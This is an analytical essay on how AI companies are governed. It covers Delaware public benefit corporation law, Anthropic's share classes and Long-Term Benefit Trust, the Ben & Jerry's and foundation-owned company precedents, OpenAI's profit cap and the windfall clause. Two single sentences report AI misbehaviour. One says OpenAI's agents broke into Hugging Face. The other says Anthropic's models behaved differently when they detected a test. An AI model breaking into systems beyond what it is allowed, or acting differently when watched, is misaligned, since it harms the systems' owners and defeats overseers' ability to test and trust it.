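Musk bought Twitter in 2022 for about $44 billion. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the sale to explain PBCs to the Associated Press. He imagined that Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong person to "police the public square", but had an offer from him far above what their advisers said the company was worth. In his view, their duties to shareholders would have obliged them to sell.

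If Twitter's advisers valued the company at $40 a share, refusing Musk's offer would have cost its shareholders more than $11 billion. Once the board of an ordinary Delaware company decides to sell control, it must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. It cannot accept less because of worries about public debate.

Gadinis's account is slightly too strict, because a board that has not put the company up for sale can refuse a bid if it honestly believes the company is worth more. In 2011 a Delaware judge let the directors of Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, keep blocking an offer of $70 a share because they thought the company was worth at least $78. But Twitter's directors could not have refused Musk's bid just because they distrusted him, and to refuse it over the price they would have had to disagree with their own advisers.

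If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors could have given distrust of the buyer as their reason for refusing to sell. In July 2026 Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that a PBC's directors have no duty to get the highest price when they sell control. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) explains that such a duty would contradict the directors' duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's public benefit and the interests of others it affects. The judge left open whether courts should review a sale of control more strictly than other decisions, perhaps by asking whether the directors' balancing was reasonable.

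The directors of this imaginary Twitter could just as lawfully have accepted the bid. The shareholders' $11 billion also counts, and the statute does not rank a fair public forum above it. Users could not have sued over either decision. If the directors had refused, Musk could have asked the other shareholders to replace them, because shareholders still elect the board of a PBC.

The ruling came from a financing dispute that had little to do with protecting the public. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was about to fall below the cash balance its lenders required. Two investment funds, which already held about a quarter of its shares and nearly $109 million of its debt, offered to lend it more. In return, they could convert their debt into shares and own almost 85% of the company. The other shareholders' stake would shrink from 74.5% to 15%, and they got no vote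 on the deal. Law360's *Del. Chancery Axes Student Loan Co. 'Unfair' Lender Deal Suit* quotes a description of the borrowing as "highly dilutive".

A committee of three directors with no stake in the deal approved it after hiring its own advisers and looking for better offers. Some shareholders sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder. Cook dismissed the suit because the shareholders had complained only about the price, while a PBC's directors must inform themselves about all three interests. The shareholders' later claim that the committee had not balanced those interests gave no details and did not change the outcome.

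In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues describe the ruling as the first on the duties of a PBC's directors, and conclude that careful boards without conflicts of interest should have significant protection. The committee may well have made the right choice, since MPower badly needed the money. But the first directors known to benefit from that protection had handed control to financiers. Making boards harder to sue can protect them when they favour their largest investors as well as when they favour the public.

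### A profitable model with a modest risk

Most of a laboratory's decisions are more routine than a takeover. Suppose a PBC has finished a model that would earn $3 billion in its first year. The safety staff estimate a 1% chance that criminals will use it to do $100 billion of damage to strangers' computers. Three more months of work would lower that chance to 0.2% but reduce profit by $600 million.

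The delay lowers the expected damage from $1 billion to $200 million, so it saves strangers $800 million on average. In Hart and Zingales's terms, a director who gives strangers' losses a weight of λ prefers to wait if:

800λ > 600, or λ > 0.75

A board with a λ of 0.9 would wait, while a board with a λ of 0.5 would release the model. Either decision would be lawful if the directors had studied the risk and had no conflict of interest. Directors must consider the strangers' interests but don't have to decide in the strangers' favour.

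| The board's decision | Ordinary company | PBC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releases the model after studying the risk | Lawful | Lawful |
| Waits because it expects to gain customers' trust | Lawful | Lawful |
| Waits only to protect strangers, and admits it | Shareholders have grounds to object | Lawful |
| Releases the model without reading the risk assessment | Shareholders could sue | Shareholders above the threshold could sue |

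The two forms differ mainly in the third row, and even there an ordinary board could usually find a commercial reason to wait. For example, waiting would be more profitable if the company expected to pay victims for more than three-quarters of the damage. The PBC form makes the most difference when victims could recover little from the company, or when the damage would be more than it could pay for. In those cases, a PBC's board can give its real reason for waiting. But a board that would rather not wait is under hardly any more pressure to do so than it would be in an ordinary corporation.

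OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the lost profit in a case like this because of the company's agreements with the attorneys general. PBC law does not require Anthropic's directors to do the same.

### How PBCs have behaved

*The Future or Fancy?* (2021), by Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon, studied early investments in PBCs and found that ordinary venture capital funds were willing to back them. This is mildly encouraging for founders who fear that the form will put investors off, but it may also mean that investors expect it to cost them very little.

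In *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), the legal scholar Haskell Murray checked a sample of early benefit corporations, a similar legal form in other states, and found that fewer than one in ten had published the required reports on their social performance. Many were small firms that may not have known about the requirement, whereas large listed companies have lawyers to advise them. Still, the finding suggests that a reporting rule has little effect if nobody enforces it.

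The Associated Press names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva among listed PBCs, all far smaller than Anthropic. Veeva went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021 with its shareholders' approval, so public investors do not always resist the form.

Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts, listed in 2015 with a certificate of good social and environmental conduct from the nonprofit B Lab. Etsy would eventually have had to become a PBC to keep it. In 2017, after an investor publicly criticised its costs, Etsy replaced its chief executive and cut more than a fifth of its jobs. That November it said it would give up the certificate rather than convert. The case shows that a company can avoid the form just when it might begin to matter, but not whether the form would have protected Etsy, which was never a PBC.

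xAI adopted a version of the form and then dropped it. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that Musk had set it up as a Nevada benefit corporation, with the purpose of having a "material positive impact on society and the environment". The status also required a yearly public report. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), which draws on research by the legal advocacy group LASST, xAI ended the status in May 2024. It was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, and the change only became widely known after that.

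xAI's dropping of its benefit corporation status shows that a private company can abandon its legal commitment to the public without many people noticing. The later trouble with Grok's sexualised images is not good evidence that the change made xAI worse, because benefit corporation law would probably not have let the people in those images sue for a breach of the company's purpose.

### Comparing Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic

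Lévesque examines whether the practices of OpenAI, Alphabet and Anthropic match their missions as they raise more and more money. Because OpenAI has changed form twice, it can also be compared with its own past. Lévesque finds that financial interests take priority at all three companies when they conflict with the mission.

Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, the announcement of the study, states more precisely that structure "alone" does not force these companies to live up to their missions, and that selling shares to the public will weaken their incentives further. The claim about structure is well supported by the statute, which compels very little. Some of the companies' decisions are harder to reconcile with the claim that all three yield to the market.

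Anthropic and OpenAI were both public benefit corporations when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI made a deal. They also differ on advertising. ChatGPT carries advertisements, while Anthropic has promised to keep them out of Claude. That promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. The Pentagon case is a better counterexample than the advertising promise to the idea that the profit motive always prevails. But it also supports Lévesque's doubts about legal form, since two companies with the same form made opposite choices.

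A simple calculation shows how much three companies can prove. Suppose an ordinary company has a 20% chance of putting the public first in a hard case, and PBC status raises that to 50%. The probability that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic would all choose the money in one such case is:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%

If the form made no difference, and each company had a 20% chance of putting the public first, the probability that all three would choose the money would be 0.8³, or about 51%. That outcome would favour "no difference" over "a large difference" by about two and a half to one, which should change someone's opinion only a little. Each further case would add less evidence than an independent one, because the same few executives make most of the decisions at each company.

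If PBCs did behave better than ordinary companies, it might be because public-spirited founders tend to choose that form. In that case, requiring other companies to adopt it would achieve little.

### Proposed repairs

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, worry that AI start-ups have concentrated on unusual structures and may have neglected ordinary good governance. They examine OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and propose that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. Particular directors would then be responsible for knowing about the dangers, and a company could not drop the committee as quietly as xAI dropped its benefit status. The requirement would also apply to a careful company's rivals, so the company would lose less ground by meeting it.

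OpenAI's experience shows the main weakness of this idea. It already had a safety committee when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its staff had noticed warning signs weeks earlier. A committee has to hear about a danger before it can act, and it can do little without the power to stop work. Its members may also owe their seats to the investors or executives they are supposed to restrain.

A rule limited to start-ups would miss Alphabet and Meta. Companies could also avoid a single state's law by incorporating elsewhere, since Nevada and Texas already compete with Delaware to attract incorporations. A federal law would prevent that. Congress set a useful precedent after the accounting fraud at Enron, when it required listed companies to have independent audit committees. But those committees can rely on detailed accounting rules and a large profession of outside auditors, and AI safety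 has nothing as well developed.

Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, also sees monitoring as Anthropic's weak point. He credits the company with writing serious rules for itself and explaining how it applies them, but notes that insiders at Enron and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX knew of the trouble long before outsiders did. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring does not cover every use of them. Even honest directors may therefore be badly informed, which would make their reports to shareholders unreliable.

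Delaware could require PBCs to publish their reports every year and have outsiders check them against a common standard. This would be cheap for a company of Anthropic's size and would stop boards from judging their own performance. It would work only if the standard measured something important and someone penalized companies that ignored it, and the early benefit corporations fell short on both.

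Once a company is listed, securities law punishes it for misleading its investors, and Lévesque counts this as one way to hold AI companies to their word. If a company said it tested every model thoroughly when it didn't, and its shares fell when the truth came out, investors could sue. But the law protects investors from false statements and doesn't protect the public from dangerous products. A company that openly warns of catastrophe, as Anthropic's prospectus does, has a good defence if one happens. The threat of a lawsuit may also encourage companies to make vaguer promises.

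The most direct remedy would be to let people other than shareholders enforce the balancing duty. The usual objection is that directors who answer to everyone can justify almost anything, and AI makes this worse because it affects nearly everybody. Patients hoping for new medicines could sue over a model's delay while people who feared the model sued over its release, and a judge would have little basis for choosing between them. Letting only a state attorney general sue, as charity law generally does, would avoid most of these conflicts. The attorney general would still need a clearer duty to enforce than "balance", such as a requirement to fix known serious dangers before release.

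## Guardians who can override investors: Anthropic's trust, its founders and earlier cases

Delaware law leaves the directors of a public benefit corporation largely free to decide whether to put the public first, so a lot depends on who chooses them. At most companies, investors do. Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have instead given some control to mission guardians, who don't answer to investors and can override them for the sake of the company's mission.

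Fried and Reiter trace the idea to three beliefs: that a company should serve society as well as its owners, that directors chosen by investors won't do this, and that people who answer to nobody will. The last belief is the weakest, because guardians have no boss and no performance pay to keep them to their task. Shareholders can tie a manager's pay to the share price, but nobody can tie a guardian's pay to the good of humanity, because nobody can measure it.

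Guardians who depend on investors may give in to them whenever the mission becomes expensive. But if nobody can dismiss the guardians, they may misjudge the mission and carry on regardless. Most critics expect guardians to give in. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, wrote of OpenAI in 2023 that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because the company needed so much money from investors. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but add that guardians may also do too much.

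### Who elects whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading, describes five classes of share. They divide the votes and the money as follows:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
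| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The board has seven seats. According to Zinner, the trust elects four directors, one of whom needs additional approval, and the general vote elects the other three. Since the founders control the general vote, they and the trust choose the whole board. Public shareholders can't elect anyone unless the founders agree or fail to reach a decision.

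The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and can be reappointed by their colleagues indefinitely. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to fill that committee, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee. The founders therefore hear about new trustees in advance and can object informally.

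The founders decide by majority how to cast the votes of the Class F share. If they can't agree, those votes follow the split among Class A shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If one founder had left and the other six were tied three to three, public shareholders, who normally can't affect the result, would largely decide it.

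The founders lose their special vote once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace their directors only a few at a time. The trust would still elect the majority, because its right to do so does not expire.

### A dispute over a dangerous model

Suppose Anthropic has built the model from the last section, and three more months of safety work would cost the company $600 million in profit but save strangers more than that. Amodei wants to release the model now, and the trustees want him to wait.

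The trustees can't order Amodei to wait. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the October filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can advise Amodei, but he can ignore them. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring such decisions to go to the board (*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, 2026).

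The board could still overrule the chief executive. If all four of the trust's directors wanted to wait, they would outvote the other three. But they owe their duties to the company and don't have to follow the trustees' wishes. If one of them sided with the other three, the vote would go the other way.

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post written on October 7, one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors on each side, and under the charter of the time the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. With the seat empty, Amodei would therefore have won this dispute. The trustees had the right to appoint a majority of the board but went at least five months without using it.

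If the directors they appointed sided with Amodei, the trustees could replace them. But finding people willing to join a board in the middle of a fight would take time, and Amodei could release the model in the meantime. The threat of dismissal is therefore more useful in a long disagreement about safety policy than in an argument about next week's release.

Amodei's side also has a last resort if, as Mowshowitz believes, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees might well back Amodei, as OpenAI's staff backed Altman in 2023. The trustees would probably prevail only if their directors stood firm and the staff didn't side with the founders.

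Suppose Amodei wants to wait and investors want the money. Amazon and Google have no general vote, and the remaining investors have less than half of the votes. The investors' best hope would be to persuade the trustees, who have no financial reason to help them.

| Stage of the dispute | Amodei wants to release, trustees want to wait | Amodei wants to wait, investors want to release |
| --- | --- | --- |
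| Executives decide | Amodei prevails | Amodei prevails |
| The board votes | The trustees prevail if their four directors agree with them | Amodei prevails unless the trust's directors side with investors |
| Someone replaces directors | The trustees can replace four of the seven | Investors can't replace any by themselves |
| Someone overrules the trust | The founders and employees can, if they act together | Investors don't have enough votes |

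Anthropic's structure therefore protects a cautious founder from impatient investors very well, but it does less to protect the public if the founder is impatient. OpenAI's chief executive also makes the initial decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, but the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can stop the release directly, whereas Anthropic's trust has to work through directors. However, Anthropic's trustees don't sit on the company's board, while OpenAI's guardians and directors overlap.

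### What happened to the kill switch

Before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders, meaning a set proportion well above half, could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by lawyers who worked on the design, describes this power as a safeguard for stockholders and calls the trust "a kind of modest experiment". The required proportion would rise over time, because the company would need a firmer commitment to its mission as its technology became more powerful.

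Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch". They think it makes trustees less likely to do something ruinous, since investors could remove them, but also less likely to defend the mission when investors object. The power's full terms were still secret in May 2026. loops, who wrote the LessWrong post, searched the company's charter in October and found only a procedure that required the trust's own consent, so the power must be set out elsewhere, presumably in the unpublished trust agreement.

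The listing changed who could use such a power, because Class A shareholders can no longer form even a simple majority against the founders. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can overrule the trust, that power has in effect passed from investors to the people who run the company.

Anthropic's investors had some say in the plan to give its founders supervoting power. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the plan was meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. By September the company was asking its shareholders to approve it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Shareholders may have trusted the founders more than the trustees to protect the value of their shares, or they may not have wanted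 to delay a listing that would make them rich.

The change weakens Fried and Reiter's conclusion that Anthropic's arrangement was better than OpenAI's because investors could end it. Most investors no longer can. The public may be better off now that people who care mainly about returns don't have that power, but the founders are also the people the trust is most likely to need to restrain.

### Do the trustees know enough about AI?

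Mowshowitz thinks that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The four trustees in place at the listing were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to help run the charity evaluator GiveWell
- Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington
- Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank
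- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

They are accomplished, but none has made a career of AI safety, which Anthropic lists first among the trust's areas of expertise. Paul Christiano, the best-known safety researcher among the original trustees, left in 2024 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic emphasised what he could teach it about AI's effects on work and the economy.

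Specialist knowledge may matter less for choosing directors than for testing models. A trustee mostly needs to recognise good judgement and withstand pressure, as Bernanke often did during the 2008 financial crisis. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the listing to put the trust under more pressure, which would make the ability to withstand it more valuable.

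But trustees also have to notice when their directors are failing. If executives told the board that a model was safe and the directors believed them, the trustees would need to know enough to question that judgment. The directors need such knowledge too. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows how regulators test dangerous products, though AI has nothing like the established trials for new medicines. At least one trustee with long experience of AI safety would make it harder for the company to reassure trustees and directors without good reason.

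The Federal Reserve, which Bernanke once chaired, also suggests a compromise between guardians who depend on investors and guardians who answer to nobody. The president nominates its governors and the Senate confirms them, for terms of up to 14 years, so elected officials choose them but can't easily dismiss them over a decision. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. Frazier calls relying on five such people "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

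### Ben & Jerry's from 2000 to 2025

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and ran it partly to support causes such as decent wages and sustainable farming. By 1999 its shares had fallen almost 50% from their peak. Unilever, a large consumer goods company, bought it in 2000 and agreed to let it keep an independent board to protect its values.

Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats, and the other nine belonged to independent directors who chose their own successors. The board had the main responsibility for the company's social mission, the integrity of its brand and its charitable giving. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The independent directors could therefore object to the company's actions but had no managers of their own to carry out their wishes.

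For about 20 years the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. The board says that in 2008 its objections persuaded Unilever to keep open a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, whose closure would have badly damaged the local economy.

The arrangement broke down in July 2021. The board, led by Anuradha Mittal, wanted to stop sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank and East Jerusalem, and Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added that the brand would stay in Israel on different terms. The board told reporters that it had not agreed to this.

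At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments. The licensee, Avi Zinger, sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and in the territories the board had wanted to leave. The board sued Unilever over this, settled, and sued again in 2024.

Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum then limited independent directors to nine years' service, which removed Mittal and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the owner had appointed. Several former directors have challenged the new rules in court.

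Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians hurt investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern in OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Altman, which could have wiped out the investors and ended with some of the most safety-minded researchers leaving to start possible competitors. They predict that few companies will deliberately adopt guardians whom investors cannot remove.

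### How much two failures prove

Ben & Jerry's had such guardians for about 25 years, and OpenAI has had both investors and guardians since 2019. Together they had two crises in roughly 33 company-years, or one every 16 years. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be from one every five years to less than one a century. Fried and Reiter also built their theory from these two cases, so they aren't an independent test of it.

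The boycott certainly brought Unilever lawsuits and bad publicity, but the financial damage is hard to separate from the effects of the company's other troubles. Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value, about 6%, around the time of the announcement, but the company had also just released disappointing results and warned about rising costs. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of shares, which was less than a thousandth of Unilever's market value.

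Whether the guardians failed in their mission depends on what that mission was. Fried and Reiter argue that the Israeli-Palestinian conflict lay outside the company's historical mission, which concerned things like farming, charities and ingredients and was meant to be nonpartisan. But they judge the directors' failure by the directors' own idea of the mission. By the written mission, Zinger's permanent rights did little harm, and the Waterbury factory counts as a success. By the directors' view, they lost the main fight but won some concessions, including Unilever's promise to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on buying almonds from Palestinian farmers or supporting them directly. The board later complained that Unilever had not kept this promise.

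Fried and Reiter disclose that Fried has also worked as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper. This doesn't make their account wrong, but it means he is not a complete outsider.

OpenAI is also an awkward example because its directors reversed themselves within five days, which supports the view that guardians yield under pressure at least as well as the view that they do too much. The investors who might have lost everything later saw the value of their shares multiply. The researchers who left could make the industry safer or intensify the race through their new companies.

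The most important gap is that nobody can count the disasters that guardians prevent. Suppose guardians review 100 new products, ten of them dangerous, and block eight of the dangerous ones and nine safe ones. If each of those safe products would have earned $5 billion, blocking them cost the company $45 billion. If each dangerous product would have done $1 billion of harm, the guardians prevented only $8 billion of damage and the company would be better off without them, but if the harm were $100 billion each, they prevented $800 billion.

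In both cases, an observer would see nine angry product teams, a lower share price and perhaps a lawsuit. Any harm the guardians prevented would leave no record. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that AI could threaten humanity in a way that ice cream can't, and they don't claim to know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians. Their evidence is a good warning to investors, but a much weaker argument against guardians where the possible harm is enormous.

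Early evidence for the prediction is mixed. Six months later, Anthropic gave investors less power over its guardians, and investors still bought a record amount of its shares. However, Anthropic made this change by giving its founders more power, a common arrangement in Silicon Valley, and no other frontier AI firm has copied the trust.

### Companies that foundations own

Foundations have controlled some large and successful companies for decades without trouble like that at Ben & Jerry's. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77% of the votes in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, though it owns only about 28% of the shares. A trust that funds a school for poor children has roughly 80% of the votes in Hershey, the American chocolate company. Much like Anthropic, the German engineering company Bosch separates money from control. A charitable foundation owns about 94% of its shares, while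 a separate body holds nearly all the votes.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. The same group of researchers estimated that foundation-owned companies had about a 60% chance of surviving 40 years, compared with about 10% for other companies. Part of the difference is probably because founders tend to give established companies to foundations, while many ordinary companies fail when they are young and small. Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that those owned by foundations performed no worse than the others.

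These owners have less reason to quarrel with investors because they fund their charity from the company's profits. If Hershey sells more chocolate, the school has more money to spend on children. Fried and Reiter exclude such companies from their count for this reason, and exclude Bosch because it has no outside investors to override. But a frontier AI firm's mission concerns the product itself, so selling more of a dangerous model would increase the danger even if it gave a charity more to spend.

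In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation fell out with the company's board, which it thought had been too slow to respond to the American market for weight-loss drugs. The chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chairman took over as chairman of the company. The foundation had overridden the board to make the company compete harder. The OpenAI Foundation could end up behaving the same way if it comes to see its main job as making grants from its stake in the company.

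When a foundation-owned company's profits do conflict with another public interest, the cost can be large. Hershey's trust tried to sell the company in 2002, and the share price jumped. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it might hurt the local community, and the trust gave up. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, but they did not estimate what the town would have lost if it had gone ahead.

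Hansmann and Thomsen (2013) also compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies and found that those with more distance between the foundation and the company's managers tended to be more profitable. This gives some support for a separate body like Anthropic's trust over OpenAI's overlapping boards. However, Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance helped managers concentrate on profit, and an AI guardian sometimes has to make managers concentrate on something other than profit.

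### The case for seven founders

In the filing, Anthropic describes its co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They understand the technology, they hear about problems early, and nobody can hide a model's release from them in the way OpenAI's directors say ChatGPT's release was hidden from the board. They also chose the mission, and their refusal of the Pentagon's terms suggests that they will risk money for it.

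The founders' own finances also give them some freedom. Each has about 240 million shares, worth around $20 billion at the offer price, or roughly 1.3% of the company. If the three-month delay lowered Anthropic's value by the $600 million of lost profit, each founder would lose about $8 million. Once they have given away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, each would lose less than $2 million. They would then own about 2% of the company between them but still control the general vote.

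That lets the founders be cautious at little expense to themselves, but it also lets them be reckless or vain, because owners with a small stake and most of the votes bear little of the financial loss from their mistakes. Lichtenberg reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that are reassuring for investors. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. However, founders with especially promising companies can demand more votes, so the extra votes may not have caused the success. Ritter's figures also measure returns to shareholders, not how well the companies treated everyone else. Zuckerberg has similar control over Meta, which few people consider philanthropic.

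Much therefore depends on the seven founders. Four of them are enough to cast 50.1% of the general vote. Two are brother and sister, and all seven left OpenAI and have worked together for years, so they may share blind spots. If they wrongly believe that humanity is safest with Anthropic in the lead, the other shareholders can't correct them, and the trustees could do so only if they were willing to fight both the founders and their staff.

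The arrangement could also last a long time. If each founder had an independent 5% chance of leaving every year, the chance that fewer than three remained would be about 10% after ten years and about 50% after twenty. Most of the decisions that worry Anthropic's founders would probably come well before then. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. In that case, trustees who served under the founders, or people those trustees picked, would choose most of the next directors.

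## Giving away the gains

Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares and keep their votes, so they can be very generous without changing how the company operates. Sharing profits after earning them is different from running a firm for the public, which means accepting less profit when earning it would do harm. A tobacco company, for example, could donate all its profits and still harm people by selling cigarettes.

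OpenAI and Anthropic promise both restraint in how they earn money and generosity in giving it away. Friedman's division between earning and giving implies that generosity could replace restraint. If so, it would matter less who sits on the companies' boards, provided that the money arrived and reached the right people.

### OpenAI's profit cap

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

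Suppose an investor put in $10 million and could receive at most $1 billion. If her stake turned out to be worth $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the extra $500 million, but if it was worth $600 million, she would keep all of it. The limit was less generous than it sounds, because most start-ups fail. If she had a 2% chance of reaching the limit and a 98% chance of losing everything, she would receive $20 million on average, or twice her investment.

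The cap also gave investors a reason for caution once they came close to it. Suppose an investor whose returns are capped at $1 billion has a stake worth $900 million, and OpenAI is considering a gamble that is equally likely to make it worth $1.8 billion or $100 million. Without the cap, she would have $950 million on average after the gamble, so she would support it. With the cap, she can collect only $1 billion if it succeeds, which lowers her average to $550 million, so she opposes it. The cap would not discourage an investor far below her limit in this way.

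According to press reports in 2023, the limits were to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled them in less than four years. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped them instead. The nonprofit in effect gave up its claim to everything above a high limit in exchange for its 26% stake and the right to extra shares.

Whether that was a good exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. OpenAI did not publish the total of its limits, so suppose they would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion. Leaving aside later share issues and the right to extra shares, the nonprofit would get:

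| OpenAI's eventual value | Under the cap | With a 26% stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The stake is worth more to the public than the cap if OpenAI is only moderately successful. But the cap was meant for the extreme case, in which one company captures a large part of the world's wealth, and the public gave up a great deal in that case. The limits were set by contract, but they lasted only until OpenAI and its investors wanted different terms and two attorneys general allowed the change.

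### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a contract that any AI company could sign. The company would promise, long before it had the money, to donate a large part of any profits that were enormous compared with the world economy.

The payments could work like income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit. If world output is $120 trillion a year, an illustrative clause might charge nothing on annual profits up to $120 billion (0.1% of world output), 1% on the slice from there to $1.2 trillion, 20% on the slice from there to $12 trillion and 50% on anything above that. A company with $3 trillion of profit would owe 1% of $1.08 trillion plus 20% of $1.8 trillion, or about $371 billion.

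| Annual profit | Donation | Share of profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | Nothing | 0% |
| $160 billion | $0.4 billion | 0.25% |
| $1 trillion | $8.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $3 trillion | $371 billion | 12% |
| $15 trillion | $3.67 trillion | 24% |

Alphabet's operating profit is running at about $160 billion a year, so the clause would hardly affect even one of the world's most profitable companies. The promise is easy to get because a company that thinks a windfall unlikely gives up little by signing.

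A promised share of windfall profits may be hard to collect. Bova and colleagues warn that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. A company could also avoid paying by spending all its revenue on salaries and rented computing power, because it would then report no profit however powerful it became. Anthropic had an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026, so it would have owed nothing for that period, although investors soon valued it at $1.5 trillion. A charity that owns shares doesn't have this problem, because its wealth grows with the company's value.

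### What a promise does before the money arrives

O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted the clause to spread the benefits of AI. Bova and colleagues found that it could also make AI development safer. They added it to the race model, in which a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4, leaving a 60% risk of disaster.

Suppose every firm agrees that the winner will donate a share τ of the prize. The firms don't value the donations quite as much as their own profits. On a scale from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster), they put them at 0.2. Losing the race now hurts less, because part of the winner's prize goes to something the loser likes. In the model, this multiplies the firms' enmity by:

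(1 − τ)/(1 − 0.2τ)

If the winner donates half, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.2/0.28, or about 0.72, without the follower wanting to overtake, and the risk falls to 28%. A donation of about 65% would eliminate the risk. The leader's expected payoff also rises, from 0.4 to 0.87, because it gives away money that a disaster would probably have destroyed.

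Firms that sign before they know who is ahead have to promise the whole prize to guarantee full safety. A firm that then finds itself 0.2 ahead would rather donate 65%, but the full promise is worth 0.8 to it, which is still better than no clause. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to back out. In this example, however, a firm more than 0.4 ahead would do better without the clause, since it could be fairly safe anyway and keep its winnings. The company with the biggest lead, and perhaps the biggest windfall, would therefore have the most reason to back out.

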